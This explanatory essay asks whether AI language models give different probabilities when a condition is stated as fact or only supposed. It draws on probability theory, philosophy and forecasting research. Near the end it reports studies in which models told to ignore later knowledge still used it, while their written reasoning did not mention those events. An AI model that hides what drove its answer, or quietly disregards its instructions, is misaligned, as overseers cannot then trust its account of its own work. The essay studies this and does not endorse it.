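# Do AI models give the same probability to a situation presented as fact and as supposition?

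## The two ways of asking, and why the difference matters

A user can describe a situation to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask for the probability of an event. Often the question includes a condition, such as how likely an early election is if the government falls. The user can either state that the government has fallen or ask the model to suppose that it has. The model can give different probabilities in the two cases, even though the event is the same.

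In an invented case, a country's government is in trouble. Let B be the fall of the government, and A a general election within the next three months. A model puts the probability of B at 0.40. It gives A a probability of 0.55 when the user asks it to suppose B, and 0.15 when the user asks it to suppose that the government survives. When the user tells the model in a fresh conversation that the government has fallen, it gives A a probability of 0.70.

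The prompts behind the 0.70 and the 0.55 follow the same paragraph of background on the country, and they differ by two words. The first reads:

> The government has fallen. What is the probability that the country holds a general election within the next three months? Answer with a number between 0 and 1.

And the second:

> Suppose that the government has fallen. What is the probability that the country holds a general election within the next three months? Answer with a number between 0 and 1.

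The first prompt uses the *factual framing*, in which the user states that B has happened and then asks for the probability of A. The second uses the *suppositional framing*, in which the user asks the model to suppose B without saying that it is true. The *framing gap* is the first answer minus the second, here 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. In a third framing, the *reported framing*, the user says that someone claims B ("a newspaper says that the government has fallen") and leaves the model to judge whether the claim is true.

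The 0.55 is a *conditional probability*, the probability of A on the condition that B is true, written P(A|B). It is a ratio:

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

If we imagine 100 ways the next three months could go, the model's numbers imply that the government falls in 40 of them and that the country holds an election in 22 of those 40. The probability of an election if the government falls is therefore 22/40 = 0.55. The 60 futures in which the government survives are left out of the calculation. Under the rule philosophers call conditionalization, a forecaster who then learns B and nothing else should also give 0.55. That makes the 0.70 look odd, though learning nothing else is a demanding condition.

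### Two comparisons that look like this one

A user could also ask, "Now that the government has fallen, how likely is a general election in the next three months?" This rewords the factual prompt but still presents B as fact. According to *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), "For a perfect world model, logically equivalent phrasings would yield identical behavior." Real models fall short of that by widely varying amounts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models that grade other models' work, paraphrasing the grading instructions four ways. The verdicts agreed poorly across the versions, although human annotators mostly thought the versions asked for the same thing. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) measured probabilities instead of verdicts and found a milder effect. The probabilities stayed largely stable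 under ordinary paraphrases, but not when the order of the evidence changed.

The second experiment is closer to forecasting, so wording may distort its results less. But it is only one design, and some of the 0.15 gap in the government example could still come from the two extra words. Before attributing the gap to the status of B, a researcher needs to know how much the model's answer changes when the wording changes but the status of B doesn't.

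The other comparison is also called "framing", a term psychologists have long used for describing one outcome as a gain or as a loss. For example, a treatment that saves 200 of 600 patients can also be described as leaving 400 to die. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models risky choices worded both ways. The models picked the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. The difference shrank in every model when the prompt included two cards with more information about the options, though a change in the prompt's format may account for part of that. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), the shift between the two wordings was about five times as large when the good outcome had a 20% chance as when it had an 80% chance.

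Those are big effects. But the gain and loss wordings carry the same information, so a model that answers them differently has made a mistake, whichever answer is better. B is different because "The government has fallen" gives the model news that "suppose that the government has fallen" does not, so there may be a good reason for the answer to change.

### How a model comes to state a probability

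A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. An answer such as "0.70" is produced the same way, token by token, often after the model has written out some reasoning.

A researcher can get two different probabilities from a model. One is the number the model writes. The other is the probability it gives to a particular next token. For example, a researcher can ask "Will there be an election?" and read off the probability the model gave to "Yes" before any answer appeared. The way a researcher gets a probability from a model is called *elicitation*, and the choice between these two probabilities is a large part of it.

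The two need not match, and Wagner and Abend (2025) trace the reason to training in *Express Your Doubts*. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to reproduce patterns in human text, and people write about the world selectively. For example, models lean toward describing bananas as green, presumably because few writers mention that a banana is yellow. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers to instructions, often followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards individual answers rather than a spread of probabilities.

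If a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model rewarded for calling tosses correctly does best by calling heads every time, so its next-token probability for "heads" should climb toward 1. That makes the probability useless as an estimate of how often the coin lands heads. Wagner and Abend argue that the sound way to get the 0.6 is to have the model write it down.

The evidence is mixed on whether written numbers are also more accurate in practice. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that in chat models they match real frequencies better than token probabilities do. But a review summarized in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that confidence stated in words was less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. Different measurement methods may explain part of the disagreement, since *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of method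 can change which kind of confidence does better, even for the same set of answers.

Users see written numbers, and many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) uses a typical prompt for written forecasts, in which the model has to give a number from 0 to 1 for each listed outcome and a rationale of two or three sentences. All four numbers in the government example are also written. A gap between a written 0.70 and a token probability of 0.55 would not show the effect of framing, because the way of asking would have changed along with the status of B.

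### Checking a forecast against events

A forecaster has good *calibration* when its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. The *Brier score*, the usual measure of accuracy, is calculated for each forecast and then averaged. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the government falls and the country holds an election in time, the model's 0.70 scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 and its 0.55 scores (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025. Lower is better, so 0.70 is the more accurate forecast in this case, but it would have been the less accurate one if no election had been held in time.

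One question proves very little, and the published figure is always an average over many. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 and a perfect one gets 0, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, point out. For a sense of what good forecasters manage, take the 16 US Senate races in Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Good Judgment is a company that sells the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They averaged 0.086 on the day before the vote, and the prices on the betting market Polymarket averaged 0.101. (Both figures assume that Mary Peltola won Alaska, which was then too close to call.)

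A forecast under a supposition is harder to score, because if the government survives, there is no outcome to compare with the 0.55. But anyone can measure the framing gap today by giving a model both prompts and subtracting one probability from the other.

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If the government in question fell before that date, the model may remember whether an election followed, and then neither prompt tests its judgment. Researchers therefore prefer events after the cutoff or invented worlds, which are safer. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) warn that a competitive benchmark cannot rely on the cutoffs that developers report, since outcomes may be in the training data anyway. They instead have models forecast the course of simulated cities, strategy games and epidemics.

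### Who asks conditional questions

People mostly want a conditional forecast before B has happened, because they can still prepare then. Suppose a foreign ministry asks a model for a forecast that assumes a neighboring country's government will fall, and plans around the answer, 0.55. The government then falls, an official asks again, and the model answers 0.70. The plan already assumed the fall, so unless the news brought other information, one of the two numbers was a poor guide, and the ministry has no obvious way to tell which.

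Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives policy examples of conditional questions, such as what happens to crime if a city defunds its police, or to deaths if a government mandates a vaccine. According to Lee and colleagues, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, and his coauthors argued in 2017 that such policy questions matter most to decision makers and that real-world outcomes cannot resolve them. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, lets people answer conditional questions in pairs, with one forecast for if the condition is met and one for if it isn't. Prediction markets have been slower to offer them, partly because they have to refund every bet when the condition isn't met.

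AI forecasters have no bets to refund. Alexander names three companies that offer conditional forecasts (FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic). With the tool in FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a customer enters an outcome and a condition and gets two forecasts, one for the case where the condition holds and one for the case where it does not.

A difference between two such probabilities does not show that B causes the outcome, because a conditional probability covers everything that tends to come along with B, including whatever brought B about. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example in which the author played a senior policymaker deciding whether to back a legislative pause on frontier AI training. He asked Claude Opus 5 how likely it was that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion in damage. The model answered about 62% if the United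 States passed such a pause before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it did not. It had given the pause only a 1.5% chance, and it wrote that Congress would pass one only after some great shock, which would probably have done the damage already. In the same way, the rise from 0.15 to 0.55 in the government example does not mean that the fall causes the election, since one political crisis could produce both.

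The phrase "conditional forecast" can also refer to either framing. FutureSearch's customers present the condition as a supposition. Lee and colleagues use the factual framing in one part of their benchmark. They tell the model a true fact about what happened after its information ends, ask the original question again, and score the answer against the conditional probability. Both procedures are reasonable, but if a model has a framing gap, a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

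This matters more now that people have reason to rely on the forecasts. On ordinary questions, such as Metaculus's on how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls that lead statistically insignificant; a year earlier it was 20 points. Whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argued in July 2026 that it probably has. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Good Judgment has its own product to defend, but the institute also lists the 2024 date as a caveat. There is much less evidence on conditional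 questions, and in the institute's test of them, about a year before Alexander wrote, the models of the time did significantly worse.

A reader who gets 0.70 from one prompt and 0.55 from the other needs to know whether the two numbers should have been the same, and whether real models do give the same number. If they don't, the reader also needs to know what that means for acting on the forecast and for deciding whether to trust the model.

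## When the two probabilities should be equal

The model gives a probability of 0.40 that the government falls, and probabilities of 0.55 and 0.15 for an election with and without the fall. Together, these imply an overall probability of 0.31 for an election (0.40 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.15). These three probabilities are *coherent*, meaning they follow the rules of probability, whether or not they are accurate. The 0.70 doesn't break those rules either, because they apply to probabilities held at one time, and the model gives the 0.70 only after a user has told it something new. Calling the 0.70 a mistake requires a further rule about how probabilities should change.

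### The rule and its proviso

The usual rule is conditionalization, by which your probability for A after learning exactly B should be your old P(A|B). In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested whether people follow this rule, which they state with the proviso that "nothing else relevant is learned". If the same message includes the news that the president has dissolved parliament, the proviso fails, and the model should instead use the probability of an election given both the fall and the dissolution, which may be close to 1.

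Conditionalization is about learning. The link with supposing comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who described two people arguing over whether q will happen if p does, in work published in 1931. He said they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and judging q on that basis, which amounts to fixing their degrees of belief in q given p. Philosophers call this the *Ramsey test*. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2021), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, find the idea earlier, in an essay by Thomas Bayes published in 1763 that refers to the probability of a second event "on the supposition the first happens".

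On this view, the answer to the suppositional prompt is P(A|B). If the model also conditionalizes, its probability for A after learning only B equals P(A|B), so the framing gap is zero.

### The betting argument

The best-known defense of conditionalization constructs a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. The philosopher David Lewis gave this argument in *Why conditionalize?*, which he wrote as a course handout in 1972, and Paul Teller published it the next year with Lewis's permission.

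Suppose the model treats each of its probabilities as the fair price of a bet that pays $1, and will buy or sell at that price. A bettor who knows the numbers can arrange three trades:

1. The model sells the bettor a bet on an election for $0.55. If the government survives, the bet is off and the model hands the money back.
2. The model pays $0.06 for a side bet that returns $0.15 if the government falls. At a probability of 0.40, that is exactly what the side bet is worth.
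3. If the government falls, the model learns of it and then buys a bet on an election for $0.70.

| What happens | Bet sold at $0.55 | Bet bought at $0.70 | Side bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government falls, election | −0.45 | +0.30 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Government falls, no election | +0.55 | −0.70 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Government survives | 0 | no bet | −0.06 | −0.06 |

If the government falls, the model buys back for $0.70 the bet it sold for $0.55, so it loses $0.15 on that bet whether or not the country votes. The side bet returns $0.09 after its price, which reduces the loss to $0.06. If the government survives, the model loses only the $0.06 it paid for the side bet. The loss is the same in both cases and equals P(B) times the framing gap, or 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06.

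The bet that may be called off needs no special machinery. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, two ordinary bets do the same job. Here the model would sell a bet on "fall and election" for $0.22 and a bet that pays $0.55 if the government survives for $0.33, which makes $0.55 in all. If the model's answer to the factual prompt had been below 0.55, the bettor would have switched sides on the two election bets and still sold the model the side bet. If the two answers had matched, this scheme would have earned nothing. (Researchers also use losses of this kind to score the consistency of models.)

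### How much the argument proves

One objection is that the model can decline to bet. The bettor could also reverse the trades, which would give the model a sure gain of $0.06. Many defenders of the argument therefore say the loss matters only because it shows that the model has put two prices on the same bet.

But the two prices are set at different times, and someone who changes her mind between Monday and Friday has not contradicted herself. The philosopher David Christensen argued for this reason that bets spread over time don't expose a real inconsistency. Any fault would be in the forecaster's plan, because she says 0.55 today while already intending to say 0.70 if she learns B and nothing else.

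Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bettor depends on that plan, because he can't set up the side bet unless he knows today that the model will give 0.70. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, someone who picks a new probability after hearing the news, with no rule set beforehand, faces no sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument supports something weaker than conditionalization, namely that one should not commit in advance to updating in some other way.

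That can protect people, since few of them have worked out how they would react to every piece of news. A language model's reaction is easier to find out in advance, because anyone can run the factual prompt before the government has fallen and read off the 0.70. The answer may vary from run to run, in which case the bettor can count on a profit only on average. It is debatable whether two separate conversations with a model amount to one forecaster at two times, but a company that let the model set its prices in both would lose the money either way.

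Another worry is that this style of argument proves too much, because it also supports a principle called Reflection. Under Reflection, your probability for A today, given that you will later give A probability r, should be r. In Christensen's counterexample, you know that a drug will convince you within the hour that you can fly. You would be foolish to defer to your later self, yet a bettor can build a sure loss against you if you don't.

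Defenders of conditionalization have looked for a difference between the two arguments. Rachael Briggs proposed that someone who violates conditionalization loses on the bets in every possible world, while someone who violates Reflection loses only in worlds where she has the beliefs in question. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), the difference is that the person offering the bets needs infallible access to the other person's probabilities to exploit violations of Reflection, but not to exploit violations of conditionalization.

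Others are less sure that the argument for conditionalization works. Anna Mahtani argues that Briggs's test misclassifies some cases, and her own test leaves the status of conditionalization open. McNamara and Zhang argue that Lewis's version rests on a hidden assumption, which shows up when the bets are on "if" sentences. These disputes affect how harshly to judge a forecaster whose two probabilities differ. None of them is a reason to give an ordinary event like an election 0.70 when the forecaster has learned only B.

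So whether the two probabilities should be equal depends mostly on the proviso. In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) builds on a theorem of Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell to ask when a change in probabilities could have come from learning some proposition, even one that the forecaster can't put into words. With finitely many possibilities, a single change always could have, as long as it doesn't give a positive probability to something that had none before. The move to 0.70 meets this condition. A single gap therefore can't prove that a model has updated badly, because the model may have learned something besides B.

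The test is stricter for a whole set of possible changes. Huttegger proves that some weighting of the possible new probabilities must average out to the old ones. Suppose the model is certain to be told about a fall, in one way or another. Its probabilities for an election after being told, weighted by how likely each way is, must then average 0.55. If there is a 50% chance that it is told in a way that justifies 0.70, the other ways must average 0.40. If the model gives 0.70 however it is told, extra information can't explain the difference.

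### The way the news arrives

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game show has three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens door 3 and shows a goat. How likely is it that the car is behind door 1?

On average, the car is behind each door in 100 of every 300 games. If a contestant who has chosen door 1 merely supposes that the car is not behind door 3, 200 games remain, and the car is behind door 1 in half of them, so the probability is 1/2. But the host can't open the contestant's door or the one with the car. He therefore has to open door 3 in all 100 games where the car is behind door 2. When it is behind door 1, he can open either of the other doors, and if he decides by tossing a coin, he opens door 3 in 50 of those 100 games. The car is then behind door 1 in 50 of the 150 games in which he opens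 door 3, so after seeing him open it, the contestant should still give door 1 a probability of 1/3.

Both answers are right, even though the contestant takes it as given in each case that the car is not behind door 3. The difference comes from the host's habits. If he opened door 3 whenever he could, the probability that the car is behind door 1 would be 1/2 after the contestant saw door 3 open, and if he avoided door 3 whenever he could, it would be 0.

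Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, write that being told something "may carry more information than just the fact" that it is true. In their analysis, a forecaster can ignore this extra information and conditionalize on the report's content when the report is equally likely in every situation where it would be true. The host in the Monty Hall problem breaks this condition, since he opens door 3 half the time when the car is behind door 1 and every time when it is behind door 2. They conclude that the condition holds rather rarely.

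Sometimes it can't hold, as in an example from *Robust Probability Updating* (2015). Someone rolls a die and tells you either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6. If it is 3 or 4, she tosses a coin to decide which to say. If you hear "between 1 and 4" and conditionalize only on the result being in that range, you give the number 3 a probability of 1/4. The right answer is 1/6, because a 3 leads to that report only half the time, while a 1 or 2 always does.

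In cases like this, the betting argument also counts against conditionalizing, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow pointed out. Before the roll, you give "3 or 4" a probability of 1/3. Whichever report you hear, conditionalizing on its words raises that to 1/2. A bettor can buy a bet on "3 or 4" from you at 1/3 and sell it back at 1/2, so you lose for certain. Lewis's argument works only if the possible pieces of news don't overlap, as with "the government has fallen" and "the government has survived".

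In the government example, users may be more likely to tell a model about a fall when events are already heading toward an election. If they are 1.9 times as likely to mention the fall when an election will follow as when one won't, the right answer is 0.70 for the factual prompt and still 0.55 for the suppositional one. A researcher who writes both prompts from a script knows that there is no such pattern. The model doesn't have that information, so it may reasonably treat the message as one from an ordinary user.

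Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, thinks that such cases call for a new rule for updating, one that takes account of how a fact came to light. For example, Al and Betty each toss a coin. In one version, a curtain hides both coins and a sign announces that at least one has landed heads, so the probability of two heads is 1/3. In another, you see one coin land heads, without knowing whose it is, while the other is still in the air, so the probability of two heads is 1/2. In both versions, you learn that at least one coin landed heads, but you learn it in different ways.

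The orthodox reply is that you learned more in the second version, and that your evidence should include how you learned it. Yablo concedes that there is "nothing definitively wrong" with this. The prompt "The government has fallen" doesn't include how the user knows, so on either view, different assumptions about that can justify different probabilities.

### Reports that may be false

A model usually can't confirm that the government has fallen, and the user may be mistaken, writing fiction or testing the model. *Premise acceptance* is the probability that the model gives to B after a user says that B has happened. If premise acceptance is below 1, the model has not learned B in the sense that conditionalization requires.

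The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out a rule for such cases. His concern was ordinary perception, such as trying to make out the color of a piece of furniture in a dimly lit room. The new probability of A is a weighted average of the two old conditional probabilities:

new P(A) = P(A|B) × new P(B) + P(A|not B) × new P(not B)

With a premise acceptance of 0.8, the model should give an election a probability of 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.47. The framing gap would then be −0.08, and it would be correct. An acceptance of 0.8 is not especially skeptical, because to reach it from 0.40 the model has to treat the user's statement as six times as likely if the government has fallen as if it hasn't.

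The formula can only give numbers from 0.15 to 0.55. Doubt about the premise can therefore explain a factual answer lower than the suppositional one, but not an answer of 0.70. If the model gives the premise a probability of only 0.8, a factual answer of 0.70 is 0.23 too high by this rule, which is more than the 0.15 gap between the two answers.

Jeffrey's rule applies only if the report leaves P(A|B) and P(A|not B) unchanged, though it may change the probability of B. Critics have found this condition too rigid as a general requirement, and Jeffrey himself did not treat it as strict. For example, a report from a party newspaper that is campaigning for an early vote may well change the probability of an election both by changing the probability of B and in other ways.

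The reported framing openly invites this kind of doubt. A model that reads "a newspaper says that the government has fallen" and answers 0.47 may be handling the claim correctly. The gap between 0.47 and 0.55 measures how much the model discounts the newspaper's report.

### Supposing that things had gone differently

Some suppositions ask a different question altogether. Compare two that Eva and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Ernest Adams:

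> Suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy.

> Suppose that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy.

Under the first, you still know that Kennedy was shot, so you conclude that someone else did it. Under the second, you imagine that history went differently, and Kennedy probably leaves Dallas unharmed. Philosophers call the first supposition *indicative* and the second *subjunctive* or *counterfactual*. Only the indicative supposition should lead you to the same beliefs as learning the same thing would. Both sentences begin with "Suppose that", so those words alone don't show which kind of supposition a prompt contains.

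Lewis proposed a rule called *imaging* for the counterfactual kind. Of the 100 imagined futures, conditionalization uses only the 40 in which the government falls. Imaging also uses the other 60, moving the probability of each to the most similar future in which the government falls. Most of those 60 are calm, and if the government fell in a calm year, parliament might replace it without an election. If an election would follow the fall in only 12 of the 60, the counterfactual probability of an election is (22 + 12)/100 = 0.34, well below the 0.55 that conditionalization gives.

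*A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) uses cause and effect to explain the difference between indicative and counterfactual supposition. Alice works in an office with a fire alarm. If she learns that the alarm is ringing, or supposes it indicatively, she should raise her probabilities for its possible cause, a fire, and its effect, an evacuation. If she supposes counterfactually that something set the alarm off, independently of what had happened before, she should raise only her probability for an evacuation. The paper also gives numbers for the case where a friend tells her about the alarm and she believes it to a degree of 0.8.

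| Alice's probability of | Before | Alarm treated as certain | Alarm believed to 0.8 | Alarm supposed counterfactually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a fire | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| an evacuation | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.786 | 0.98 |

The probability of an evacuation is therefore the same under indicative and counterfactual supposition, because the evacuation depends on the fire only through the alarm. The two probabilities can differ for an election, because a political crisis can cause one whether or not the government falls. Learning that the government fell is evidence of a crisis, but supposing counterfactually that it had fallen provides no such evidence.

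"Suppose that the government has fallen" looks indicative. But Gebharter and colleagues caution that grammar and meaning don't always match, and people who ask "if" questions often want to know about causes. In Alexander's example, someone asks whether the economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win an election, but really wants to know whether a Democratic victory would hurt it. He also reports that the models in the Forecasting Research Institute's test of conditional questions didn't seem to fully understand the concept.

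A model could interpret the suppositional prompt as a question about causes and the factual prompt as new information. It would then give a probability of 0.34 for the first and 0.55 for the second. Each answer would be correct for the prompt as interpreted, and the difference in interpretation would explain the gap of 0.21.

### News that brings a date with it

The model's 0.40 covers a fall at any point in the next three months. "The government has fallen" means the fall has already happened, which leaves more time to organize a vote than a later fall would. Suppose a fall is equally likely in each month, and the probability that an election follows in time is 0.70 after a fall in the first month and 0.475 after a later one. The average over the three months is 0.55, but if the model is told today that the government has just fallen, it would be right to give 0.70.

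The two prompts in the government example use the same tense, so the date of the government's fall shouldn't make their probabilities differ. It will if the model takes "suppose" to also cover a fall next month.

A statement of fact may also show the model that today's date is well past its knowledge cutoff, so that much of what it believes about the country is out of date. A user who reports the fall as news would probably also mention an election if one had already been called, so the omission gives the model some reason to lower the probability it gives. A user who only asks the model to suppose a fall doesn't provide this evidence.

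### Conditions about what people know

The philosopher Richmond Thomason noticed a kind of sentence that is a problem for the Ramsey test. A standard example is "If my business partner is cheating on me, I will never know it". You could sensibly believe this about a clever partner. If you suppose that he is cheating, you might give a probability of 0.9 to never finding out. But if you learn that he is cheating, that probability drops to 0.

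This is consistent with conditionalization, because you have learned both that he is cheating and that you know it. The problem is with a careless version of the Ramsey test, in which you imagine having come to believe p and then judge q. Under that version, you would have to accept "if p is true, then I believe p" for every p, even though things can be true without your believing them. Leitgeb (2011), in *God − Moore = Ramsey (A Reply to Chalmers and Hájek)*, agrees with Chalmers and Hájek that this version is wrong, but argues that a version based on supposing p avoids the problem.

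Ordinary forecasting questions can have the same structure. One example is how likely a company's customers are to hear about a data breach within a month. If the breach is only supposed, it may still be a secret, or the company may not have noticed it. If a user reports the breach as fact, somebody has already found out, so a higher probability is reasonable.

### A checklist

The two prompts should get the same probability if the answer to each of these questions is no:

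- Does the supposition ask what would have happened in a different course of events, or what B would cause? If so, conditionalization is the wrong standard for it.
- Might the model doubt the factual statement? Then its answer should be the weighted average from Jeffrey's rule, which lies between P(A|B) and P(A|not B).
- Would people be more likely, or less likely, to report B when A is on the way? A gap in that direction can be right.
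- Does the factual prompt reveal anything else that bears on A, such as when B happened or what today's date is? The supposition has to include the same facts before the answers are comparable.
- Does A or B concern who knows something, or who will find out? Learning B then changes the facts in question, and supposing B does not.

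## How to write matched questions and collect the answers

Most of the good reasons for a framing gap involve something other than whether B is presented as fact or supposition, such as a date, a doubt or an extra fact. A researcher can remove many of them in advance by choosing events carefully and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

### Choosing the events and writing the prompts

A needs a deadline and an unambiguous definition. If A is a general election, for instance, the definition should exclude regional votes. B should be uncertain and should make A more or less likely without settling it. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 can hide the effect of B. Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* that if a model already reports 100%, further support for the event can't raise the number, so nobody can tell whether the new information had any effect.

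The government example also needs a fixed date for the fall, so that both prompts refer to the same day. The background can provide one by stating that parliament held a confidence vote this afternoon, without giving the result. B then means that the government lost that vote. The numbers can stay the same, but 0.40 is now the probability that the government lost.

The background should open with today's date, because a model's own estimate of it is unreliable. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used questions such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. Models trained to follow instructions refused 54% of these prompts, and some of the answers they did give were out of date. The facts that bear on A should follow the date, such as when the next election is due and whether parliament can replace a government without one.

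The two prompts then share the background, the question and the answer format, and differ only in the sentence about B. Jhang's experiment compares the factual framing with the reported one by putting the same piece of news after either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". To keep the prompts closely matched, Jhang even wrote a rule for when to lowercase the first letter of the news.

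As a control, the researcher also asks for the probability of A with no condition, which should be 0.31 in the example if the model is coherent. Comparing this with the other answers shows whether B affects the forecast. Another control is the probability of A supposing not-B, which is 0.15 in the example. The researcher needs it to work out how far doubt about B should lower the factual answer.

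The third control is a paraphrase of each prompt. "Note that the government has fallen" adds two words to the factual prompt but still presents B as fact, and "Assume that the government has fallen" means the same as the version with "Suppose". If these versions get 0.69 and 0.56, wording changes the answers by about 0.01 and is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 0.15. But if "Note that" lowers the factual answer to 0.58, most of the gap could come from the wording.

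### Separate conversations or one

If a researcher asks both questions in one conversation, the model computes its second answer from text that includes its first. It can copy the 0.55 or adjust it slightly, so the researcher doesn't learn what it would have answered to the factual prompt alone. The order is also hard to vary, since it makes little sense to ask a model to suppose something it has just been given as fact.

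Jhang sent every question in a fresh context, including the baseline question with no new information. This is the better default here too, with any memory feature switched off because some chatbots carry information between conversations.

A single conversation still has an advantage, because a model that gives 0.55 and is then told the news is more like one forecaster learning something than two fresh copies are. Equal answers would be weak evidence, since the model may only have repeated the number in front of it, and unequal answers would be more striking for the same reason. A researcher who has time for both methods should report the results separately.

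The rules for reading the answers should be set before anyone looks at the probabilities, because after seeing them it would be easy to unintentionally choose the rule that gives the more interesting gap. Jhang required a last line in a fixed form and had a program read the last probability given. If an answer was malformed, Jhang repeated the question once, then recorded the answer as missing if the second attempt also failed. After a trial run produced several kinds of malformed answer, Jhang revised the reading rules without looking at any probability values. Each prompt also needs to be run more than once, because the same prompt can get different answers on different runs.

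### Events the model doubts

The main obstacle is that real events are hard to use. A model may treat an event after its knowledge cutoff as false, and its training data may include what followed an earlier event.

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, *Wired* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity a little before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. The question presented the event as fact. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, replied that credible reporting did not support the premise and suggested that the user had seen misinformation.

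Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed ChatGPT's answer a couple of hours later. He blames the technology, since a language model on its own has no information from after its training. The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a training cutoff of September 2024.

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes that explanation. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. The underlying model had probably not changed in two days, so they concluded that the problem was how the system decides when to search.

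In a framing experiment, this kind of denial would produce a large gap mostly unrelated to how the model reasons about elections. If the model gives the premise a probability of only 0.1, the correct factual answer under the rule for doubtful reports is 0.19. With a suppositional answer of 0.55, the gap is −0.36.

### Events the model remembers

Older events avoid the disbelief, but the model's memory of what followed could shrink or widen the gap. The gap shrinks if memory pulls both answers toward what happened. If the factual prompt triggers the memory more strongly because it presents the fall as real, the gap measures recall.

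Telling the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date is an obvious remedy, but it failed when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, and gave them 477 questions from Metaculus. Of these, 201 had resolved before any of the models' cutoffs and 276 after all of them. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both groups about equally well.

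The instruction closed 48% of the gap in accuracy between the two groups. With it, Brier scores were still better on the earlier questions, by 0.086 for the three models trained to reason at length and by 0.064 for the other six. Human forecasters on Metaculus did only 0.011 better on the earlier questions, so a difference in difficulty is not a good explanation for the remaining gap.

A comparison between two models suggests the same thing. On questions about the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data run to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data stop in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions about later periods.

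For the government example, it matters that the instruction closed only 33% of the gap on politics and geopolitics questions, compared with 91% on business questions, perhaps because heavy news coverage makes political events easier to remember. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. In 98.8% of cases, the reasoning models did not mention later events in their written reasoning, yet their forecasts still benefited from knowledge of those events.

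Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, look for the same problem with matched prompts. They gave three models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) a few US economic statistics and asked them to forecast interest rates, inflation or growth one year ahead. The two prompts in each pair contained the same numbers, but one gave their real date and the other dated them February 15, 2030. In both, they told the model not to use knowledge from later than three years before the real date.

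A model that followed its instructions should give similar forecasts either way. The test used 80 real dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 answers per prompt, and none of the three models passed. For November 2008, all three forecast lower rates, inflation and growth when given the real date, mainly because they interpreted the numbers as the start of a recession. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave this interpretation without mentioning any real event.

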